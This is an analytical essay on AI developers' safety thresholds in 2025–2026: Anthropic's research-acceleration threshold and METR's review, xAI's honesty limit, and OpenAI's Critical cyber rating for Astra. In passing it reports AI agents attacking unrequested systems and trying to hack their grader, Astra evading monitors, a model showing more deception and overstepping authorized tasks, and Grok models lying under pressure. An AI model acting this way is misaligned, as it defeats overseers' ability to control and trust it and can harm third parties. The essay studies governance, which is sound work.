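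Amodei's essay contains one new decision rule. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. The 14-day wait is as definite as anything in the 2023 policy. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check it, but Anthropic will still decide which models advance the frontier.

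## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2026

Anthropic also decides when AI has begun to dramatically speed up its own development, the condition that makes a model "highly capable" under the company's policy. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. In a document for investors on November 10, it declared the threshold met, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

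### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

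Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold. A company moving at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year, rather than an 18-fold one, because growth compounds.

The threshold is demanding if AI can speed up research but not the construction of data centres. Computing power would still only triple in a year, so algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that time, which normally takes three years. Anthropic also notes that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

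Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again on July 8. The July revision addressed the case in which progress is steady or slowing but still much faster than it would be without AI. For example, if growth in computing power slowed, progress without AI might fall to half its old rate, and AI might restore it to that rate. AI would then have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because nothing suggests that progress will keep accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds ever better AI.

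The revision took effect a week before the assessment date for the models in Anthropic's next risk report, and it ruled out one reading under which they might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic disclosed and explained the change in its change log but, as with the security footnote of May 2025, did not state there how close it thought it was under the old wording.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's own products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the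 company seemed less confident in this rating than before, because models now scored too well on the best task-based tests for the results to be very informative. The rating therefore depended heavily on estimates of the pace of progress.

METR, the nonprofit that had worked on if-then commitments in 2023, read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

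In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

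Describing 1.97 as "less than a factor of two" is accurate but misleading when the threshold is two, because readers would have imagined a comfortable margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and Anthropic could have said that without revealing technical secrets.

The company was more forthcoming about a lapse in its safeguards. The ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025 included classifiers that screen for help with biological weapons. In the August report it disclosed that, from then until April 2026, these classifiers had not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The duty to report deviations evidently led the company to admit something it had good reason not to. The admission came late, though, because Anthropic had not noticed the gap for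 eleven months.

### METR's estimate

METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. From August 12 to October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

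Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
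| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, which is why the range in the third row is wider. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may have exaggerated the later speed-up. To explain the figure of 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

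The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) traces it from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) to about 1.7 in another, and then to 1.9 once METR added more unreleased models. Someone who saw only the released models could still argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and then returned to its old pace.

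METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, so the policy's two baselines, the historical pace and the pace expected without AI, give different results. If the pace has doubled, about 20% of the increase would have happened without AI, which makes the pace expected without AI 1.2 times the historical pace. The actual pace is then about 1.7 times the pace expected without AI. By this rough calculation, Anthropic had doubled its historical pace but would have needed to reach 2.4 times that pace to double the pace expected without AI.

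Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was therefore a close call even for someone who accepted all of METR's central figures. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her summary of the rule compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. On METR's figures, that is the easier of the two baselines to double.

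Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Some of the difference is to be expected, given Anthropic's warning about productivity. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for computing power, and the experiment may fail.

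### The redacted evidence

METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

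Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, since publishing methods for faster AI development could worsen the problem that the threshold is meant to detect. As a result, METR said, readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full report.

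In a clinical trial, the data monitoring committee sees interim results that the sponsor does not. In this case, Anthropic saw everything, METR saw much of it, and the public saw only a conclusion. METR could examine records but could not try the unreleased models, though it had not requested that access.

### Three versions of a filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a filing with US regulators. Zinner compared the first version, from October 26, with the amendments of November 2 and November 10.

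In October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it met the threshold, and deleted a line stating that none of its current models exceeded it. It based this determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

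METR finished its work at Anthropic four days before the second version and published its findings five days before the third. The outside review may have prompted the determination, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Investors can sue over a misleading statement in such a filing, so a company has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a voluntary policy.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic says it does not think this model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the filing, which concerns where the company's research is heading rather than one model.

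The policy has a gap. It requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, but dramatic acceleration describes the pace of research across models. If Anthropic meets the threshold by expectation, it can say that it has crossed without having any model that triggers the requirement. Anthropic had METR review the August report, so the gap has not mattered yet.

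### Evidence that arrives late

The argument for acting on expectations is that waiting for measurements to confirm a change takes too long. Suppose a benchmark index normally rises by one point a month, the company finishes a model every two months, and each model's score is uncertain by three points either way. If the pace doubles, the next model will be only two points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. The gap will exceed three points with the following model, four months after the change. By then the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in eight months, and it will have started using the new models to build their successors.

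In the filing, Anthropic described much of its evidence as lagging. The Federal Reserve had the same difficulty in 2021, when it tied its guidance to actual inflation and employment. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording lets the company act earlier and is probably the best phrase in the definition.

Outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some evidence, including forecasts of future models' results. The filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. The public will therefore have no forecast to compare with actual progress, and if progress is faster than Anthropic expected, nobody will know whether the company waited too long.

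Anthropic's chief executive had already been less cautious in public. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its next generation. He was describing the whole industry, not making a formal finding under the policy, but he published this a month after Anthropic's figure of "less than a factor of two" and two months before the determination.

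### What the policy required

Anthropic lists five plans for a developer that has passed this threshold. It will pay for unconventional security research, and it will keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble from people or models. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically, become better than outside bug hunters at finding jailbreaks, and have at least one outside expert review its reporting on all of this work. Anthropic had announced in October that it had already met the jailbreak goal.

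Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are far stricter. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no group, even one backed by a leading state, and none of the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also argue that its models have no dangerous goals, using evidence that accounts for possible tampering by the models themselves. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if other developers do not, and crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige it to delay anything.

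Crossing this threshold did not trigger any decision about the pace of development, which may have made the crossing easier to declare. Karnofsky had argued that a company will admit a crossing more readily if the admission has milder consequences. Anthropic's declaration is consistent with this, although it came only after a review that the company could not fully control.

### What Anthropic did

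The more demanding steps came from Amodei's essays on "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. He wrote the first essay in response to the acceleration and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

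He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside experts, called *embedded evaluators*, ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

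In the second essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He presented Anthropic's new measures, including the 14-day wait and the delayed training run, as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily. Nolan also reported a pause on the release of the company's next model.

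| Measure | Did Anthropic promise it in advance? | Did the policy tie it to the threshold? | What would end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five plans in the policy | Yes | Yes | A revision of the policy |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, in September | No | No end date; Anthropic describes the access as ongoing |
| 14-day wait | No | No | The passing of 14 days, for each new model |
| Delay to the next model | No | No | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment, no earlier than January |

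Thus, no written rule required the measures that slowed development. The embedded evaluators come closest to a commitment that Anthropic made and then visibly kept, and they can help outsiders verify the others. The 14-day wait resembles a central bank's calendar guidance because its length doesn't depend on what the company learns about the model. For the delayed training run, Anthropic stated a purpose but no public test of whether it had achieved that purpose.

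The measures are also small compared with the acceleration. The company can keep using its existing models for research during the 14-day wait, so the delay does not stop all progress. Even if it did so for six weeks of a year, a doubled pace would fall only to about 1.8 times the old one.

### Reasons and critics

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers. Current models show many of these problems, and he now supports slowing down because he believes an extra year or two to work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He still opposes a full halt because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has large benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop", which is a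 loose if-then commitment whose condition is a change in the company's own belief.

Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic. He notes that a doubled pace has arrived several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and adds that, by simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting the evaluators. He also inferred that the company's business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. The November delay shows that he was partly wrong about the first point. If he is right about the second, Anthropic's main commercial goal is to go further beyond a threshold that it regards as dangerous.

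Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, which is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that Anthropic speeds up the field by staying ahead.

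Beyond the disagreement over tactics, there is a more basic objection to a company deciding these things at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing the race down. Karpf's objection to this arrangement does not depend on Amodei being insincere.

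In 2026, Amodei and McCandlish had the final say on each risk assessment. Amodei had publicly said that progress was drastically faster, and McCandlish defended withholding the evidence. METR publicly disagreed with them, but it could not make the determination or release the data behind it. At little commercial cost, Anthropic could also submit a dated forecast for its next few models and let METR announce later whether the forecast had been right.

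## Thresholds at OpenAI and xAI

METR spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic and could not determine whether the company had crossed its research threshold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models, once had a threshold that anyone could check by comparing two numbers. It published the threshold in August 2025 and within a week released a model that exceeded it. OpenAI describes its thresholds in words and has an internal group judge whether a model has crossed one.

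### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allowed deployment only if a system lied less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure. Testers give a model a reason to lie, for instance by having it write publicity for a company with something to hide. They also question it neutrally to find out what it believes. They count a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them. Dodging a question doesn't count as lying, so a model that dodged every question would have a lie rate of 0%.

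Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, had scored 43%, which was already within the limit, so the rule required no improvement. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. xAI had chosen MASK because people might be more likely to lose control of an AI system that tends to deceive.

Six days after the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI wrote that this raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but it acknowledged in the same document that it had run the test because people could use the model for general chat. It did not mention the limit, which had no exception for coding models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,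 argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models because they act as well as talk.

The framework did contain an escape clause that allowed xAI to decide, for a particular type of release, that the benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark identified. xAI could have invoked this clause and explained the benefits, but it played down the test result instead.

### What a single number invites

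The later results look much better, but xAI kept changing how it measured them:

| Model | Reported dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 27% for a single agent; no result for several agents working together | A "modified version" of MASK |
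| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 0.67% | MASK with new grading |

Grok 4 Fast, whose scores appear in Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 49%, just within the limit. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish 49% from 51%. A developer can exploit this noise by testing several versions of a model. A model that really lies 51% of the time has about a 26% chance of scoring below 50%. If the developer tests four such versions and the results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but its rule did not prevent it.

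A developer can also improve the score without making the model much more honest in general. The questions are public, so the developer can train on similar ones. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that instructing models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%. Users benefit if the model they use gets the same instruction, but the gain may not last if a business customer writes its own.

xAI (2025) kept the limit word for word in December, in a revised framework written to comply with California's law. The limit was therefore still in force in April, when xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a result from the modified test without explaining the modification. There was no result for the version in which several agents work together, because the test's instructions interfered with theirs. xAI released that version too, so nobody outside the company could check it against the rule.

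xAI (2026) dropped the limit from the framework it put into effect on June 30. The company now weighs all the available evidence and reaches an "overall judgment". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it launched Grok 4.5 eight days later. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the honesty score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company also stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role. This is a sensible correction because playing a role isn't lying, but it can only lower the score. xAI gave no result under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from a more honest model.

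Medical researchers would recognize this as outcome switching. xAI could have avoided most of the problem by reporting both gradings whenever it changed the test. Still, the numeric limit was useful because anyone with the two documents could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it. A model that scored 71.9% would not break any written rule under the June framework.

### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with *High* capability would significantly increase an existing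 danger of such harm, while one with *Critical* capability could create a new kind of danger. For cybersecurity, the definitions are:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
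| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but the scores alone don't determine whether it has. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, so they are much less independent than a clinical trial's data monitoring committee.

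The 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas its old policy had ruled out releasing anything above "medium".

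OpenAI's clause is stricter than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which also applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold. The requirement to announce an adjustment is especially valuable because it stops OpenAI from using the clause quietly. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and in a race with several careless rivals, the conditions could often seem to hold.

### The Midas Project's allegation

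The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleges that OpenAI broke its framework in February 2026 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. As Gallagher recounts, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard for misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model causing harm on its own initiative. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also carry out long tasks without human direction, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Adler, the former OpenAI employee, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

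The framework's text mostly supports the critics, though OpenAI's reading is possible, if strained. In the table of thresholds, the requirement's only condition is large-scale internal use, and long-range autonomy appears in the description of the risk. A separate passage on autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capability in any category, but the framework labels this a "potential response".

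An appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. It says that one way OpenAI can show its misalignment safeguards are adequate is to argue that the model can't act autonomously, and that OpenAI is supposed to support this argument with tests. A company with no robust test of autonomy can't rely on the argument and needs other safeguards. Whether OpenAI broke the rule also depends on how widely it used the model internally and how good its protections were. Outsiders have no easy way to find out, and no independent body could settle the dispute.

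### Astra reaches Critical

That summer, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a third party's systems while taking a cybersecurity test, in what the company calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Its unreleased model Astra was not involved. Separately, OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, as it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

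OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a further test, which involved exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system.

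On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. The published examples cover far fewer systems than the "many" in the definition, so a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that Astra didn't meet the threshold. OpenAI didn't argue this, which is a point in favour of letting people judge such cases. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after the rating.

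| What the framework said about Critical models | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified Critical-standard safeguards and security controls | Paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held its largest training run until August 28, and continued smaller-scale work |
| Have safeguards in place during development | Isolated Astra's training more strictly and, after August 7, required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
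| OpenAI "expects" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Said on August 18 that it would revise the framework, but announced no new version when it rated or released Astra |
| Deploy only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Judged on September 1 that they did, and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

Whether OpenAI obeyed the halt depends on when the duty began. If it began on August 7, the continued smaller-scale training is hard to reconcile with the rule unless OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards. If it began with the formal rating on September 1, OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient by then and never had to halt. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't clearly extend the halt to them. OpenAI can also end a halt itself by specifying suitable standards.

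OpenAI did slow down, and it describes the cost and delays as great. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so an accident may have contributed as much to the slowdown as the rule did.

The release decision is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

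These results show a large improvement, but the framework never specified how much would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the 2025 version for leaving this unclear even for High models. Because the framework sets no required refusal rate, there is no basis for judging 91.5% a pass or a fail. OpenAI based its decision on its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause about rivals.

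### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

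OpenAI had partly committed itself in advance. In August it announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and by early September it had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. But neither announcement included a pass mark. The Preparedness Framework didn't provide one either, because its thresholds are for capabilities, and a model can become more deceptive without becoming more capable. Judging by the public record, OpenAI decided in advance to test the model but appears to have made a fresh judgment about the results. Jain's reference to company standards suggests that OpenAI may have had a firmer internal rule, but outsiders can't check the decision against it.

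That makes it hard to predict OpenAI's later decisions from this one, though it still counts in OpenAI's favour, because shelving a finished model is expensive. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) noted in the dated change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. It could have publicly promised then not to release any successor that did worse on those tests. If GPT-6.1 was indeed more deceptive than Astra on them, this simple rule would have prevented its release, and anyone with both sets of scores could have seen why.

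## What the cases have in common and where they differ

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without a published rule that required it. In most of the other cases the rule came first, and each rule has at least some of the same seven parts:

| Rule | Indicator | Level | Judge | Action | Escape clause | Review date | Duty to disclose deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered clinical trial | Primary outcome | Usually 5% significance | Researchers, then journals | Report the planned outcomes | None | None | Yes, under CONSORT |
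| Biogen's futility rule, 2018 | Conditional power | Below 20% for both doses in both trials | Independent committee advises, Biogen decides | Stop both trials | Committee may consider "other data" | One analysis, about halfway | None in the rule |
| Preregistered psychology study | Planned measures | Usually 5% significance | Researchers; also reviewers for Registered Reports | Run the planned analysis | Seldom written | None | Depends on the journal |
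| Bank of England, 2013 | Unemployment | 7% | Statisticians measure, committee decides | No rate rise before 7% | Three knockouts | None | None specific |
| Reserve Bank of Australia's yield target, November 2020 | Three-year bond yield | 0.10% | Market sets the yield, board decides | Buy bonds to hold the yield down | None published | None fixed | None specific |
| Federal Reserve, September 2020 | Employment and inflation | Maximum employment, and 2% inflation on course to go higher | Rate-setting committee | Keep rates near zero until both are met | Emerging risks, with no number | None | None specific |
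| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Dangerous capabilities | Defined for the nearer levels only | Anthropic | Add safeguards or pause | Extreme emergency; from 2024, a less careful rival | Regular updates, no fixed date | Added in 2026 |
| Anthropic's research threshold, 2026 | Pace of AI progress | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | Anthropic | Pursue five plans, with no required delay | Stricter steps depend on rivals | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Noteworthy departures |
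| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Tests and other evidence of capability | High and Critical, defined in words | OpenAI's leaders | Add safeguards; at Critical, halt until it has specified them | A rival without comparable safeguards | Update expected before Critical | Must announce use of the escape clause |
| xAI's honesty limit, 2025 | Lie rate on MASK | Below 50% | xAI | Release only below the limit | xAI judges that benefits outweigh risks | No fixed date | None specific |

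Nearly every central bank and AI developer here gave itself an escape clause, but none has publicly used one. The conditions for using the Bank of England's never arose, and the Federal Reserve's was too vague to force a decision. For AI developers, using an escape clause can be more embarrassing than rewriting the rule, because it can require statements that rewriting does not. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic's 2024 clause would have obliged it to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own. xAI would have had to argue that the benefits of a coding model outweighed a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

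It also mattered who judged whether a condition had been met. The Bank of England relied on official unemployment statistics, and nobody disputed whether the rate had reached 7%. The Federal Reserve decided for itself what counted as maximum employment, and its critics thought the labour market was tight long before the Fed did. All four AI rules leave that judgement to the developer, although anyone could check xAI's number.

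Biogen's is the only rule in the table that clearly made its maker stop expensive work, and that halt was probably a mistake.

### Four ways to lose credibility

Some organizations changed a rule without announcing it. Of the 161 German trials that changed a primary outcome, only two disclosed it in the publication. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of three councils that oversaw its framework and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear justification for either company's changes. It adds that a company may simplify its public document while improving its private practices. But outsiders can't tell whether those practices have improved, so they have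 reason to discount the whole framework.

Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause, for reasons that its escape clauses did not cover. Doing so openly was much better than silence, since people could argue about the reasons, but it still damaged trust. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Companies that had changed nothing lost credibility too. The change also raised doubts about the promises that Anthropic kept. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even the commitments in its new policy.

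An organization can also keep its rule honestly and find that the indicator no longer tracks the aim. British unemployment, for example, reached 7% while the economy still had plenty of spare capacity. This kind of failure damages trust in the organization's judgement more than in its honesty. It may be a greater danger in AI, where models can pass most of the quick biology tests without showing that they are dangerous. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

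The Federal Reserve had the opposite problem to Anthropic's, because it followed its guidance on interest rates for too long. This probably did some damage to its reputation for controlling inflation.

Critics who punish every departure from a rule may deter opportunists, but they also give honest organizations a reason to hide changes or keep bad rules. Mowshowitz accepts some of this risk. He expects AI developers to alter or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but argues in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that they should honour it even then. Otherwise, a developer can always decide that a particular crossing doesn't count.

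His position is easier to defend for AI safeguards than for interest rates. The Federal Reserve's rule called for waiting while inflation rose. A needless safeguard or pause wastes a developer's time and money, but it seldom lets a danger grow, unless a less careful rival takes the lead. Such mistakes can still be expensive, as Biogen found.

### What a rule reveals about its maker

People judge an organization's promises partly by how it handled earlier ones. Suppose a developer has said it will loosen its safeguards only under a stated condition, such as a reckless rival taking the lead, and outsiders think the developer is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic. A principled developer loosens its safeguards with probability 0.9 if the condition is met and 0.05 if it isn't, because it may occasionally have a good reason that it failed to foresee. An opportunistic developer loosens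 them with probability 0.6 whether or not the condition is met.

Bayes' rule shows how far outsiders should revise their view. With even odds at the start, the chance that the developer is principled after a change is

condition met: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

condition not met: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6) ≈ 8%

A developer gains only a little trust from a change that follows the rule, because an opportunist would often have made the same change, but it loses nearly all the trust it had if it makes a change outside the rule.

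These figures require outsiders to know whether the condition was met. If the wording is so vague that they can only guess, with an even chance each way, the principled developer's overall probability of changing course is 0.475, halfway between 0.9 and 0.05. Their conclusions then barely move from 50%:

| What the developer does | Condition met | Condition not met | Outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
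| Changes course | 60% | 8% | 44% |
| Does not change course | 20% | 70% | 57% |

A vague commitment protects an opportunist from the 8%, but it also denies a principled developer the 70%. The problem gets worse if the developer decides whether its own condition was met. If an opportunist always claims that it was, and a principled developer claims so only when it is true, someone who cannot check the claim should lower their estimate of the chance that the developer is principled to 43%. By the same logic, admitting that no stated condition applied should count in an organization's favour. Anthropic did something like this in version 3.0, when it justified the change without invoking its escape clause.

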